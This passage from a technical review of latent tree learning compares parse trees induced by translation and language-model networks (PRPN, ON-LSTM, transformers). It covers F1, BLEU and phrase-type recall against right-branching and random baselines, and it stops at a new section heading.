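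Chang and Rafferty also compared the 50 sentences with the most accurate predictions and the 50 with the least accurate. Sixteen of the worst sentences, and none of the best, left out a word that would have made the structure clearer, as *He pronounced the homework finished* leaves out *was*. The worst sentences were also more than twice as long, so they had more chances to contain any given construction. But length can't explain why 26 of the best sentences and only 5 of the worst had infinitives, which *to* marks clearly. The encoders seem to depend on visible markers of structure. A parser with an explicit grammar was less accurate than the encoders overall, but 9% more accurate on the worst sentences.

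### Early models that learned trees by translating

Bradbury and Socher (2017), in *Towards Neural Machine Translation with Latent Tree Attention*, built a translation model that didn't need reference trees. Its encoder and decoder both formed constituents while processing text one character at a time, and it learned through reinforcement learning where each one should begin and end. They trained it on a small collection of German and English image captions. It scored 28.5 BLEU, compared with 32.0 for an ordinary character-based model.

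Its trees were shallow, mostly grouping characters into words and sometimes a few words into a phrase, such as *a woman*. This is partly due to the training rewards, which penalized constituents with only one part, as well as beginning or ending two constituents in a row, making purely left- or right-branching trees less likely. Bradbury and Socher call the result a reasonable segmentation and shallow parse, but they did not score the trees against a treebank or parser. The phrases may reflect little more than the rewards and the spaces between words.

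Tran and Bisk used dependency trees, which link each word to its head, the word it depends on, and have no constituents. In *the cat sat*, for example, *the* depends on *cat* and *cat* on *sat*. Their encoder calculated a probability for every possible link, and the decoder could use the linked words when translating. They scored the trees by the share of correct links.

The results seemed to depend on the target language. If we ignore which word of each pair is the head, 50.4% of the links in Russian sentences were correct in a model that translated into Arabic, and 41.9% in a model that translated into English. Linking neighbouring words scored 47.3% on the same measure. When the head also had to be correct, the two models scored 28.9% and 24.8%, both below the 32.9% of a simple branching rule.

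This appears to contradict Chang and Rafferty, but the two Russian models also had different training data. The Arabic model learned from 11.1 million sentence pairs from the United Nations, and the English one from 2.1 million pairs of mostly news and web text. Chang and Rafferty's comparison is better evidence about the effect of the target language because they kept the text the same. However, they tested what a classifier could recover from the encoder, and the target language might affect only the tree a model would form by itself.

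Bastings, Aziz and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Latent Sentence Structure in Neural Machine Translation*, allowed any pattern of weighted links between words, whether or not it formed a tree. They added this component to three encoders. One used only word vectors and positions, one combined each word with a few neighbours, and one was an LSTM that read the sentence in both directions. These are the BLEU scores for translation from Japanese into English and from English into Japanese:

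| Encoder | Japanese to English, without links | With links | English to Japanese, without links | With links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 18.1 | 23.2 | 18.1 | 24.3 |
| Neighbouring words | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 26.7 |
| LSTM | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.7 | 29.1 |

The links helped the two simpler encoders but made little difference to the LSTM. In the English-to-Japanese LSTM model, words usually linked to nearby words, and the links became trivial. The LSTM probably already provided the information about distant words that the links could have added. Williams and colleagues found a similar effect in entailment, where the choice of tree mattered less once a recurrent network had processed the sentence.

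None of these three studies showed that a model could learn to produce good constituency trees from translation. Htut and colleagues' 2019 review went further and concluded that none of the models had induced consistent, non-trivial trees, which is too broad. Bradbury and Socher didn't measure the quality of their trees, Tran and Bisk's trees beat a simple baseline on one measure but not another, and Bastings and colleagues' links were trivial only with an LSTM.

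### PRPN and ON-LSTM as translation decoders

Htut and colleagues tried translation again with two designs that had already produced good trees as language models. They expected the trees to improve because the source sentence would give the decoder extra information about meaning.

The translation models used PRPN and ON-LSTM as decoders, each with attention to the states of an ordinary LSTM encoder that read the source sentence in both directions. The PRPN decoder was a simplified version that omitted the estimate of the next word's split score and predicted the next word directly from the current hidden state. A third decoder, an ordinary LSTM with attention, served as the baseline for translation quality.

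The training data came from two collections of translated talks, IWSLT'14 for German to English and IWSLT'17 for Chinese to English. For comparison, PRPN and ON-LSTM were trained as language models on the English half of the German–English data. Each model was trained five times with different random starting weights. To produce the trees, the decoders were given the source sentences and human English translations from the test set, and the results were scored against trees from the Stanford Parser.

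The table shows the German–English results for decoders that worked with whole words. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over the five runs.

| Trees | Translation, median F1 | Translation, best run | Language model, median F1 | Language model, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN | 53.0 (15.2) | 56.1 | 44.6 (3.0) | 48.4 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 1 | 42.4 (13.5) | 45.5 | 20.4 (2.6) | 24.0 |
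| ON-LSTM, layer 2 | 28.5 (16.5) | 49.4 | 38.1 (1.3) | 38.8 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 3 | 19.7 (12.5) | 45.3 | 27.4 (4.9) | 32.5 |

PRPN's median was 8.4 points higher after translation training than after language modelling. The median for ON-LSTM's best layer was 4.3 points higher, but the best layer differed between the two objectives. Htut and colleagues concluded that translation provides a richer signal for learning trees, and described their result as the first success at latent tree learning with a translation objective.

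In the Chinese–English experiments, some of the decoders produced whole words and others produced pieces of words. Here are the median F1 scores:

| Trees | Whole words | Pieces of words |
|---|---|---|
| PRPN | 37.9 (12.5) | 46.7 (0.9) |
| ON-LSTM, layer 1 | 23.1 (10.8) | 41.9 (11.9) |
| ON-LSTM, layer 2 | 47.0 (13.6) | 29.2 (7.5) |
| ON-LSTM, layer 3 | 15.0 (9.5) | 29.4 (11.2) |

With whole words, ON-LSTM's second layer had a higher median than PRPN, the reverse of the German–English result. These figures show that translation models can produce fairly good trees when trained on another language pair. They don't show whether translation does so better than language modelling, because the paper gives no scores for language models trained on the English half of this data.

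### Words in pieces

Translation models often divide rare words into pieces so that they can handle any word with a limited vocabulary. A parser needs whole words, so Htut and colleagues parsed the English sentences first and then replaced each divided word with a left-branching group of its pieces. In their example, *green-light* becomes ((gre en-) light).

This adds two constituents to the reference tree, *gre en-* and the whole word. The whole word is relatively easy to find, because a mark on each piece except the last shows that the word continues. But *gre en-* is in the reference only by convention. A model that produced (gre (en- light)) would lose a match, although neither grouping reflects English syntax, so F1 scores for pieces and for whole words are not comparable.

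The decoders didn't always keep the pieces of a word together. PRPN correctly grouped the three pieces of *chemosynthesis*, but one of the ON-LSTM trees split *rising* and grouped *ing* with the next word, *billion*.

PRPN's results varied much less with pieces. The standard deviations were 2.4 for German–English and 0.9 for Chinese–English, with medians of 47.0 and 46.7. These are the most reproducible translation results in the paper, but Htut and colleagues trained no language models on pieces, so we don't know whether translation had any advantage over language modeling in this setting.

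### Whether translation is the better signal

The runs behind the medians in the German–English comparison varied widely. PRPN's median was 53.0 and its best run scored 56.1, so three of its five runs were within about 3 points of each other. The standard deviation was 15.2, so at least one of the other two must have scored about 27 or less. By the same reasoning, the average of the five runs can't have been much above 48, or about 4 points above the average for the language models.

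At least three PRPN translation models beat the best of the five language models, and at least one did far worse than the worst of them. This suggests that training PRPN on translation can produce better trees but does not do so reliably. Five runs are too few to estimate well how often it fails.

ON-LSTM's results are weaker evidence because its best layer changed between runs when it was trained as a translation decoder. As a language model, it had its best trees in the second layer in all five runs, as in the original ON-LSTM paper. Htut and colleagues write that the decoder's first layer had the highest median and maximum F1, but their figures show the highest maximum, 49.4, in the second layer. If the second layer had been chosen in advance, based on the earlier work, the median would have been lower for translation (28.5) than for language modelling (38.1). Averaged over the three layers,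 the medians are almost the same, at 30.2 for translation and 28.6 for language modelling.

The translation models and the ON-LSTM language models also used different optimisers. The translation models all used Adam, with settings that Htut and colleagues had chosen on German–English development data. Htut and colleagues note that the ON-LSTM language models are very sensitive to the choice of optimiser. They also couldn't reproduce ON-LSTM's published perplexity on newspaper text, reaching 81.1 instead of about 56, so a better-trained language model might have produced better trees.

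They did check one alternative explanation. The translation decoders had the German sentence when they processed the English one, and this might have helped them directly, without their having learned more about English phrases. To reduce this help, they gave the decoders an empty source, consisting only of the marker that ends a sentence, and ran them on the WSJ test set. These are the median F1 scores:

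| Trees | Translation, empty source | Language model, talks | Language model, newspaper text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN | 43.7 (13.2) | 37.1 (8.5) | 32.5 (6.7) |
| ON-LSTM, layer 1 | 38.7 (12.6) | 19.1 (2.7) | 21.9 (2.2) |
| ON-LSTM, layer 2 | 26.3 (15.6) | 34.6 (1.9) | 20.5 (7.3) |
| ON-LSTM, layer 3 | 19.8 (6.8) | 21.4 (6.1) | 25.1 (6.8) |

PRPN still had a higher median after translation training, but its best translation run and its best language model scored almost the same, at 46.9 and 46.8. The standard deviation implies that at least one translation run scored about 22 or less, which is roughly what random trees score.

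The empty source should not change PRPN's trees, because their split scores depend only on the last few English words. Any advantage must therefore come from what PRPN learned in training, which supports Htut and colleagues' explanation in one respect. The test is more useful for ON-LSTM, because its split scores depend on the hidden state, which the source may influence.

Evidence from other methods is mixed. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs of similar size on the same five million English–German sentence pairs, using only the English half for language modelling. Classifiers that used their hidden states predicted supertags with these accuracies:

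| Training task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language modelling in both directions | 92.6% |
| Translation, with attention | 92.2% |
| Language modelling, left to right only | 84.0% |

A bidirectional language model trained on only one million sentences reached 92.5%, so translation had no advantage over bidirectional language modelling. It did have a large advantage over left-to-right language modelling, but much of that may come from the encoder's ability to read the words on both sides. Htut and colleagues compared decoders, which work from left to right in both tasks, so their results don't contradict Zhang and Bowman's. Zhang and Bowman also cite earlier work in which translation encoders represented parts of speech and word forms better than decoders did, which suggests that the decoder isn't the best place to look for what models learn from translation.

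The more general idea that information about meaning improves induced trees has better support. Chen and colleagues used paraphrases to find strings that carry meaning as a unit, and raised F1 by an average of 7.85 points across five kinds of grammar and four languages. Like a paraphrase, a translation keeps many phrases together as units. But their method directly rewards trees for containing such phrases, whereas a translation decoder is trained only to predict the right words.

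### The missing comparison with right-branching trees

Htut and colleagues do not score right-branching trees against the reference trees. The right-branching F1 they list for each model, such as 18.5 for PRPN trained on German–English, measures how closely that model's trees match right-branching ones. The paper's only trivial baselines are random and balanced trees, which both score 21.3 on the WSJ test set.

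PRPN's median score after translation training is 43.7. Shen, Tan and colleagues, who scored without punctuation, give right-branching trees 39.8 on the same test set. If that baseline applied here, PRPN's median would be about 4 points above it, and the median for every language model and every ON-LSTM layer would be below it. The 2018 replication of PRPN, which counted punctuation, gives right-branching trees 16.5. PRPN's median would be 27 points above that baseline.

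It isn't clear which figure to use. The two scores of 21.3 match the 2018 replication and differ from those in papers that ignore punctuation, such as *FastTrees* (2021), which reports 18.6 for random trees and 24.5 for balanced ones. This suggests that the scoring counted punctuation. But Htut and colleagues write that they removed punctuation from the Wall Street Journal text. If they also removed it from the test sentences, right-branching trees would probably score at least 35, and the 21.3s may have come from the 2018 paper. The newspaper results therefore don't establish that the translation models found more phrases than a rule that ignores the words.

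The German–English scores are probably safer, because that text kept its punctuation and a plain right-branching tree would score poorly on it. A right-branching tree that first splits off the final full stop could do well on talks, whose sentences are usually simpler than a newspaper's, but the paper has no score for it.

### BLEU does not predict F1

Restarts of the same model, which differ only in their random starting weights, can translate about equally well while producing trees of very different quality. For PRPN trained on whole words from the German–English data, the standard deviation across restarts was 0.5 for BLEU and 15.2 for F1. A run whose trees had an F1 below 28 therefore translated almost as well as one whose trees scored 56. Htut and colleagues conclude that translation quality is not a good indicator of the quality of the induced trees, and that these models can translate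 well without using the tree structure.

A comparison of the decoders also shows no steady benefit from the tree-forming components. These are the median BLEU scores:

| Decoder | German–English, words | German–English, pieces | Chinese–English, words | Chinese–English, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 26.1 | 30.7 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| PRPN | 29.6 | 31.0 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| ON-LSTM | 28.3 | 29.9 | 16.2 | 15.4 |

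PRPN's lead of 3.5 points with German–English words shrank to 0.3 with word pieces, and in Chinese–English it was slightly behind the LSTM. ON-LSTM did worse than the other models on sentences of more than 40 words. Htut and colleagues suggest that this is because its limited number of units restricts how deep a tree it can represent.

Tran and Bisk had seen a similar mismatch. One version of their model had to choose a single head for each word, while the others could spread the choice over several. For German sentences, forcing a single head raised the share of correct links from 21.5% to 26.3% but lowered BLEU for translation into English from 33.7 to 33.4. They suggest that the structures that help with translation need not match any standard linguistic theory. For instance, their model often linked a verb directly to its subject where the reference tree had a different link, which makes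 sense if the links mainly help to get agreement right.

This is also a practical problem for anyone who wants trees from a translation model. They can't tell from BLEU which of five runs has learned phrases, so they need reference trees to choose the right one.

### Trees from translation transformers

Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, extracted constituency trees from ordinary transformer translation models, which have no tree-forming component. They trained models to translate between English, French and German on about 486,000 sentences from the European Parliament. Each encoder had 96 attention heads, which separately compute how much each word's representation draws on the other words. In about two-thirds of the heads, several neighbouring words often attended to the same position, and these groups frequently looked like phrases.

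They treated each such group as a candidate phrase and weighted it based on the strength of the attention, summed over all heads. They adjusted the weights so that short phrases had no advantage, then searched for the binary tree with the highest score. The procedure used no reference trees.

| Source language | Trees from translation models | Best balanced tree | Same method, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
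| English | 32.6 to 32.8 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| German | 42.6 to 43.6 | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| French | 41.9 to 44.2 | 31.3 | 25.3 |

Training added about 10 to 19 points over random weights. But the baselines don't include right-branching trees, even though Mareček and Rosa attribute the low English scores mainly to the strongly right-branching trees of the English parser. Using only the heads that gave the best trees added 3 to 10 points. Selecting them required reference trees for 100 sentences, and Mareček and Rosa warn that the improvement is probably somewhat inflated.

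Unlike the other F1 scores in this section, theirs counts a span as correct if it doesn't partly overlap any constituent in the other tree, even if that tree has no matching span. Any grouping within *the old grey cat* is therefore correct, and so is any grouping of the pieces within a word. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, discusses these scores alongside the 40.1 that the smaller XLNet language model reached on newspaper text. That score requires exact matches, so comparing it with theirs can't establish which task teaches more syntax.

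The closest later experiment to the one with PRPN and ON-LSTM is by Kai, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Grammar Induction for Language Understanding and Generation*. They gave a transformer's encoder a component that calculates split scores, and used the scores to guide its attention. The model trained on the same IWSLT'14 collection of talks, but partly on translation and partly on filling in hidden words. Its trees had an F1 of 35.0 for German and 31.3 for English when compared with trees from Stanford's CoreNLP parser.

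The component raised BLEU from 34.7 to 35.9 for German-to-English translation and from 28.9 to 29.3 for English-to-German. Here too, tree quality had little connection with BLEU. When Kai and colleagues also gave the component information about which tokens were pieces of split words, English F1 rose from 25.1 to 31.3, but BLEU rose by only 0.1.

Their scores are well below PRPN's 53.0, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect, including the network, the training task, which side of the translation the trees describe and how divided words are treated. Kai and colleagues also didn't set out to compare translation with language modelling. No one appears to have repeated that comparison with PRPN or ON-LSTM since 2019, so the evidence that translation is the better signal still comes from five runs of each model.

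## Accuracy by type of phrase

Phrase-type accuracy, which some papers call label recall or segment recall, is the share of reference constituents of each type that also appear in the induced trees. Researchers use it to find differences that F1 can hide. For example, two sets of trees can have the same F1 even if one contains most of the noun phrases and few of the verb phrases, while the other does the reverse.

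### Recall without precision

Suppose again that a network produces ((the cat) ((sat on) (the mat))). The reference tree has two noun phrases, a verb phrase and a prepositional phrase. The induced tree contains all of them except *on the mat*, so accuracy is 100% for noun and verb phrases and 0% for prepositional phrases. The wrong span, *sat on*, does not lower any of these figures. To calculate precision for noun phrases, we would need to know which induced spans are supposed to be noun phrases, but the induced tree has no labels. For this reason, Shayegh and colleagues report only recall by type, as does *Tree-Averaging Algorithms for Ensemble-Based Unsupervised Discontinuous Constituency Parsing* (2024).

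The method in *Unsupervised Full Constituency Parsing with Neighboring Distribution Divergence* also labels phrases by type, so its precision can be calculated for each type. But in the test of this precision, it labeled constituents that annotators had already marked, so the results measure how well it labels phrases, not how well it finds them.

A binary tree can't raise its accuracy by adding spans, because their number depends only on the length of the sentence. It can still favour one type of phrase at the expense of others, as the trivial trees do. *Rule Augmented Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (2021) lists these percentages, taken from an earlier paper:

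| Trees | Subordinate clauses | Verb phrases | Noun phrases | Prepositional phrases | Adjective phrases | Adverb phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching | 68 | 71 | 24 | 42 | 27 | 38 |
| Left-branching | 5 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Balanced | 7 | 8 | 27 | 18 | 27 | 25 |
| Random | 8 | 12 | 23 | 18 | 23 | 28 |

Without punctuation, a right-branching tree contains every phrase that runs to the end of the sentence. Many English verb phrases and subordinate clauses do, so the tree contains about 70% of these two types, even though it is built without any information about the words. It contains about the same share of noun phrases as a random tree.

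### Whole sentences, short phrases and rare types

A constituent that covers the whole sentence always counts as found, because its span is trivial. Suppose a test set has 100 clauses, 40 of which are whole sentences, and a model finds 15 of the other 60. Its accuracy is 55% if we count all the clauses, but 25% if we leave out the whole sentences. Zhang leaves them out and notes that earlier papers did not.

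Short phrases are easier to find by chance. If a program splits a sentence at the gaps between words in random order, a phrase of *m* words in the middle appears only if the two gaps at its edges are split before the *m* − 1 gaps inside it. The probability is 2/(*m*(*m* + 1)), or 1/3 for two words, 1/15 for five and 1/55 for ten. At either end of the sentence, only one edge needs a split, so the probability is 1/*m*. Zhang's random trees, built this way, contained 26% of adverb phrases but only 10% of subordinate clauses, so an accuracy of 40% would be much further above chance for the clauses.

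Accuracy on rare types may depend on a handful of phrases. In their replication of PRPN, Htut and colleagues point out that the WSJ test set has only one interjection phrase, so a model's accuracy on interjections is either 0% or 100%. ON-LSTM's first layer scores 100% and its second layer 0%, although the second layer's trees are far better overall.

Interjections are a poor test even with more examples. On the entire Wall Street Journal section, RL-SPINN found 51% of them and random trees found 40%, although RL-SPINN's trees, which are nearly always left-branching, did worse than random trees on noun, prepositional and adjective phrases. Interjections are usually short and come at the start of a sentence, where every group in a left-branching tree begins.

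### Noun, prepositional and adjective phrases

The early papers on PRPN and ON-LSTM concentrate on three more common phrase types. These are the percentages of each type that each model found in the WSJ test set, in its run with the best F1. *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022) repeats the ON-LSTM figures.

| Trees | Training text | Noun phrases | Prepositional phrases | Adjective phrases |
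|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN-UP | newspaper | 54.4 | 17.8 | 24.8 |
| PRPN-LM | newspaper | 63.9 | 24.4 | 26.2 |
| PRPN-UP | AllNLI | 65.5 | 32.7 | 28.7 |
| PRPN-LM | AllNLI | 59.7 | 61.5 | 37.8 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 1 | newspaper | 23.8 | 18.3 | 38.1 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 2 | newspaper | 61.4 | 55.4 | 46.2 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 3 | newspaper | 57.5 | 47.2 | 44.8 |
| Random | – | 22.3 | 16.0 | 17.4 |

All four PRPN models found more than half of the noun phrases. Their accuracy on prepositional phrases ranged from barely above chance to 61.5%. The two AllNLI models had similar F1 scores in these runs (39.8 and 42.8), yet one found nearly twice as many prepositional phrases as the other.

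The comparison between PRPN and ON-LSTM is less certain. The replication counted punctuation, so the models also had to separate a phrase at the end of a sentence from the full stop, which may have lowered PRPN's figures. When Kim, Dyer and Rush tuned both models for parsing and scored them without punctuation, PRPN found 57.2% of prepositional phrases and ON-LSTM found 54.4%.

Htut and colleagues also give accuracy by type for their translation decoders and the matching language models, again scored against the Stanford Parser's trees.

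| Training | Trees | F1 | Noun phrases | Prepositional phrases | Adjective phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | PRPN | 42.0 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 40.8 |
| Language modelling | ON-LSTM, layer 2 | 38.1 | 54.6 | 37.2 | 22.3 |
| Language modelling | ON-LSTM, layer 3 | 19.9 | 55.3 | 13.2 | 21.0 |
| German–English | PRPN | 53.0 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 37.0 |
| German–English | ON-LSTM, layer 1 | 42.4 | 51.6 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
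| German–English | ON-LSTM, layer 2 | 49.4 | 70.5 | 52.6 | 50.0 |
| Chinese–English | PRPN | 37.9 | 49.4 | 41.2 | 24.1 |
| Chinese–English | ON-LSTM, layer 1 | 36.8 | 49.5 | 26.9 | 31.1 |
| Chinese–English | ON-LSTM, layer 2 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 66.4 | 38.8 |

The PRPN language model and the first layer of the German–English ON-LSTM have almost the same F1 on the same sentences (42.0 and 42.4). But PRPN found 46.3% of prepositional phrases and the ON-LSTM layer only 24.7%, and PRPN also did better on noun and adjective phrases. The ON-LSTM layer must therefore have done better on other types of phrase. These were probably verb phrases and clauses, which the paper doesn't list, because the layer's trees were much closer to right-branching ones (an F1 of 45.4, compared with 25.7 for PRPN).

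F1 can also differ widely when accuracy on one type of phrase is equal. The second and third layers of the ON-LSTM language model each found about 55% of noun phrases, but the second layer's F1 was almost twice the third's.

Htut and colleagues conclude that the translation models are good at discovering noun and prepositional phrases. For PRPN, translation training raised accuracy on prepositional phrases by 18.5 points and on noun phrases by 6.8, but lowered it on adjective phrases by 3.8. These figures compare one run of each model, and F1 varied widely between runs of the translation model. Htut and colleagues describe the runs as those with the median F1, but some, including the one for the German–English ON-LSTM's second layer, have the F1 of the best run. They also list the same noun and prepositional phrase accuracies for the Chinese–English decoder's first and third layers, which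 looks like a copying error because the third layer's F1 is only 15.0.

### Five copies of ON-LSTM

Zhang's study avoids several of these problems. It averages results over five separately trained copies of ON-LSTM, subtracts the accuracy of random trees, and leaves out rare phrase types and whole sentences. The copies performed much like the original, with an average perplexity of 56.3 and an F1 of 46.4 for the second layer.

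The average F1 between copies, or self-F1, was 65.7 for the second layer and 24.8 for random trees. A shared preference for right-branching trees is unlikely to explain this agreement, because in Kim, Dyer and Rush's experiments ON-LSTM had a self-F1 of 71.3 but an F1 of only 31.0 against right-branching trees. Copies can also agree on trees that mostly differ from the treebank's. The first layer had a self-F1 of 56.5 but an F1 of only 23.4 against the treebank.

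Zhang then measured the second layer's accuracy by phrase type on Section 22 of the treebank. The table gives some of the results, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Type of constituent | ON-LSTM | Random trees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question clause (*did prices fall*) | 77.8 | 15.6 | +62.2 |
| Verb phrase | 55.5 | 12.5 | +43.0 |
| Noun phrase | 56.8 | 22.5 | +34.3 |
| Prepositional phrase | 52.8 | 18.7 | +34.1 |
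| Simple clause | 32.6 | 10.8 | +21.8 |
| Adjective phrase | 44.9 | 24.5 | +20.3 |
| Adverb phrase | 44.8 | 26.2 | +18.6 |
| Subordinate clause | 20.8 | 10.2 | +10.5 |
| Joined part inside a noun phrase | 26.9 | 17.1 | +9.7 |
| Modifier inside a noun phrase | 5.9 | 21.5 | −15.6 |
| Multi-word conjunction (*as well as*) | 15.0 | 37.5 | −22.5 |

Subtracting the random score changes the order of the phrase types. ON-LSTM found a larger share of adverb phrases than of simple clauses, but it was further above chance on the clauses. The top and bottom rows should carry less weight because their averages and standard deviations are consistent with totals of only nine question clauses and eight multi-word conjunctions.

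ON-LSTM often found a whole noun phrase but rarely its internal structure. In *Secretary of State James Baker*, the treebank groups *Secretary of State* as a modifier of the name. ON-LSTM's trees contained such groups much less often than random trees did. The model did slightly better than chance on parts joined by a conjunction, such as *white shirt* and *blue jeans* in *the white shirt and blue jeans*. Zhang found no pattern in how the model divided these complex noun phrases.

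### The split before the verb

ON-LSTM was 43 points above chance on verb phrases but only 10.5 points above chance on subordinate clauses, although both are fairly long and contain verbs. Zhang traced this difference to one consistent error, in which ON-LSTM gives too high a split score just before a verb.

The sentence *traders sold the shares before prices fell sharply* shows the effect. Suppose that the scores are highest at *sold*, then at *fell*, then at *before*. Greedy splitting gives

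(traders (sold (((the shares) (before prices)) (fell sharply))))

This tree contains the noun phrase *the shares* and both verb phrases, *sold the shares before prices fell sharply* and *fell sharply*. It is missing the subordinate clause *before prices fell sharply* and the simple clause *prices fell sharply*, because the split before *fell* cuts through both. Accuracy is 100% for verb phrases and 0% for both kinds of clause. F1 is 55, compared with 73 for a right-branching tree, which contains every phrase and clause except *the shares*.

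In general, a constituent appears in the induced tree only if no gap inside it scores higher than the gaps at its edges. A high score before the verb helps keep verb phrases intact, as well as question clauses, which nearly always begin with a verb. In other clauses, that gap is usually inside the clause, so a high score there can split it.

Zhang checked thirty subordinate clauses by hand. The highest split was correctly placed at an edge of the clause in 10% to 30% of them, depending on the copy, with an average of about 19%. This is close to the 20.8% of subordinate clauses that the model found in the larger test. In most of the other clauses, the highest split came just before the verb.

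### Whether left-to-right prediction causes the error

Zhang speculates that the error occurs because ON-LSTM reads left to right and has to score a word such as *before* without access to the later words that show whether it opens a clause or a short phrase. A verb is a much clearer sign that a large constituent has begun, so the model may learn to rely on verbs.

As a remedy, Zhang proposes training on masked language modelling, in which a model predicts hidden words from the rest of the sentence, or on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Li and Risteski's proof supports the general idea, but it concerns artificial grammars, not English clauses. Nobody appears to have tested the idea directly by changing only the context that ON-LSTM can use and counting the splits before verbs again.

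Other models provide indirect evidence. *StructFormer* (2020) describes a transformer that computes split scores from the words on both sides and is trained with masked language modelling. It also lists results for Tree Transformer, an earlier, similar model. The first row below is from Section 22, and the others are from the WSJ test set.

| Model | Words available for building the tree | Subordinate clauses | Verb phrases |
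|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, Zhang's copies | current and earlier | 20.8 | 55.5 |
| ON-LSTM, tuned for parsing | current and earlier | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| PRPN, tuned for parsing | current and a few earlier | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Neural PCFG | whole sentence | 52.5 | 33.8 |
| Tree Transformer | both sides | 36.4 | 38.5 |
| StructFormer | both sides | 48.7 | 43.0 |

Kim, Dyer and Rush's ON-LSTM found 51.2% of subordinate clauses while reading from left to right, so this reading order doesn't force a model to miss four out of five. Kim, Dyer and Rush had chosen the model's settings by F1 on validation trees, whereas Zhang used the settings of the original language model. Comparing StructFormer only with Zhang's copies of ON-LSTM would therefore make context on both sides seem more helpful than these results suggest. Considering the whole sentence doesn't ensure that a model finds subordinate clauses,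 since the neural PCFG does so and did hardly any better on them than Kim, Dyer and Rush's ON-LSTM. Zhang's explanation may still account for some of the errors, because even the tuned ON-LSTM missed about half of the clauses.

A simpler test would be to sort ON-LSTM's errors by the word that opens the clause. *Although* nearly always introduces a clause, while *before* and *after* often don't. If Zhang is right, ON-LSTM should split before the verb less often in clauses that open with *although*. Zhang's thirty clauses are too few for this comparison, but the treebank has many more.

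### A good total from one habit

Accuracy by type can reveal that much of a good F1 comes from a single habit. The clearest case is URNNG, which Kim, Rush and colleagues compared with PRPN. The two models had nearly equal F1 scores, 40.7 and 41.2, but found very different phrases:

| Trees | Subordinate clauses | Verb phrases | Noun phrases | Prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URNNG | 74.8 | 76.6 | 39.5 | 55.8 |
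| PRPN | 28.9 | 27.3 | 63.9 | 55.1 |
| Right-branching | 68 | 71 | 24 | 42 |

URNNG scores very high on clauses and verb phrases, but only 6 or 7 points above right-branching trees. Its lead is about 15 points on noun and prepositional phrases. This fits the strong resemblance between URNNG's trees and right-branching ones. PRPN found fewer than half as many verb phrases as the right-branching rule but more than twice as many noun phrases, so its score can't come from following that rule. It might come partly from a different rule, such as starting a new group at *the* or *a*. Unlike right-branching, such a rule would depend on the words, but it would fall well short of general phrase structure.

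The choice of baseline also changes the interpretation of Zhang's results. ON-LSTM improves on random trees more for verb phrases than for noun phrases. Compared with right-branching trees, it is about 33 points ahead on noun phrases and 11 ahead on prepositional phrases, but 15 behind on verb phrases and 47 behind on subordinate clauses. The right-branching figures come from another paper and a different section of the treebank, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 33 and 47 points. ON-LSTM's accuracy on noun phrases is therefore the best evidence that it learned phrases from the words.

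Later systems made large gains on the phrase types that were difficult for ON-LSTM. When Chen and colleagues trained a compound PCFG with paraphrases, its accuracy rose from 40.8% to 71.2% on verb phrases and from 52.2% to 81.0% on subordinate clauses. Across five kinds of grammar, the gains averaged 26.7 points on verb phrases and 22.7 points on subordinate clauses. Right-branching trees already do well on both types, so a stronger right-branching bias could explain these gains on their own, but accuracy on noun phrases also improved.

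The final parser in *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* found over 80% of each of the four main types of phrase (noun phrases, verb phrases, prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses) but only about 55% of adjective and adverb phrases. A general bias toward right-branching trees could explain its accuracy on verb phrases and subordinate clauses, but not on noun phrases, because right-branching trees contain only 24% of them.

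## Whether a higher tree score goes with better use of syntax

It is easy to read a high F1 as a sign that a network is good at syntax, but that could mean three different things:

- A tree is recoverable from the network, so some procedure can derive it from the internal values.
- The network uses the tree, so its output would change if that structure were missing or different.
- The network behaves grammatically, for example by giving *the cats on the mat sleep* a higher probability than *the cats on the mat sleeps*.

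F1 directly measures only whether a tree is recoverable, and a network can contain a recoverable tree without using it. Shi and colleagues' copying network, for example, needed little or no syntax for its task, but a parser could still have worked from its final states. A network can also get many verb forms right from word associations, without any tree. In the experiments described so far, F1 had little connection with perplexity or BLEU, and an entailment model performed almost as well with random trees as with a parser's.

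### PRPN without its parsing network

PRPN's split scores affect its predictions by design, because they determine which earlier states the model can attend to. What needs testing is whether it matters that the scores resemble the heights in a tree. Shen, Lin and colleagues removed parts of the model and measured perplexity on the Penn Treebank test:

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full PRPN | 61.98 |
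| No gated attention in the predict network | 63.65 |
| Ordinary attention in both networks, no parsing network | 64.42 |
| No gated attention in the reading network | 64.63 |
| Ordinary two-layer LSTM | 65.81 |

Without the parsing network, perplexity rises by 2.44, so the model gives the actual next word a probability about 4% lower on average. Shen, Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that structural information helps control attention.

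Two of the other versions are equivalent to PRPN with trivial trees, although the paper doesn't present them that way. In a left-branching tree, the split scores rise from each word to the next, so all the gates are open, as in ordinary attention. In a right-branching tree, the scores fall, so each word can reach only the state just before it, as in an ordinary LSTM. The learned scores therefore predict 2.4 points better than left-branching trees would and 3.8 points better than right-branching ones.

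So the best limits on attention depend on the words, but they may not follow phrases, because a model that attended further back at verbs and prepositions might do just as well. Shuffling the scores within each sentence, or replacing them with heights from treebank trees, could test this. The closest experiment is Du and colleagues' work on ON-LSTM, where pushing the gate towards treebank heights barely improved prediction. The table also has only one figure for each version, so we can't tell how much the differences would vary between training runs.

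### ON-LSTM on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

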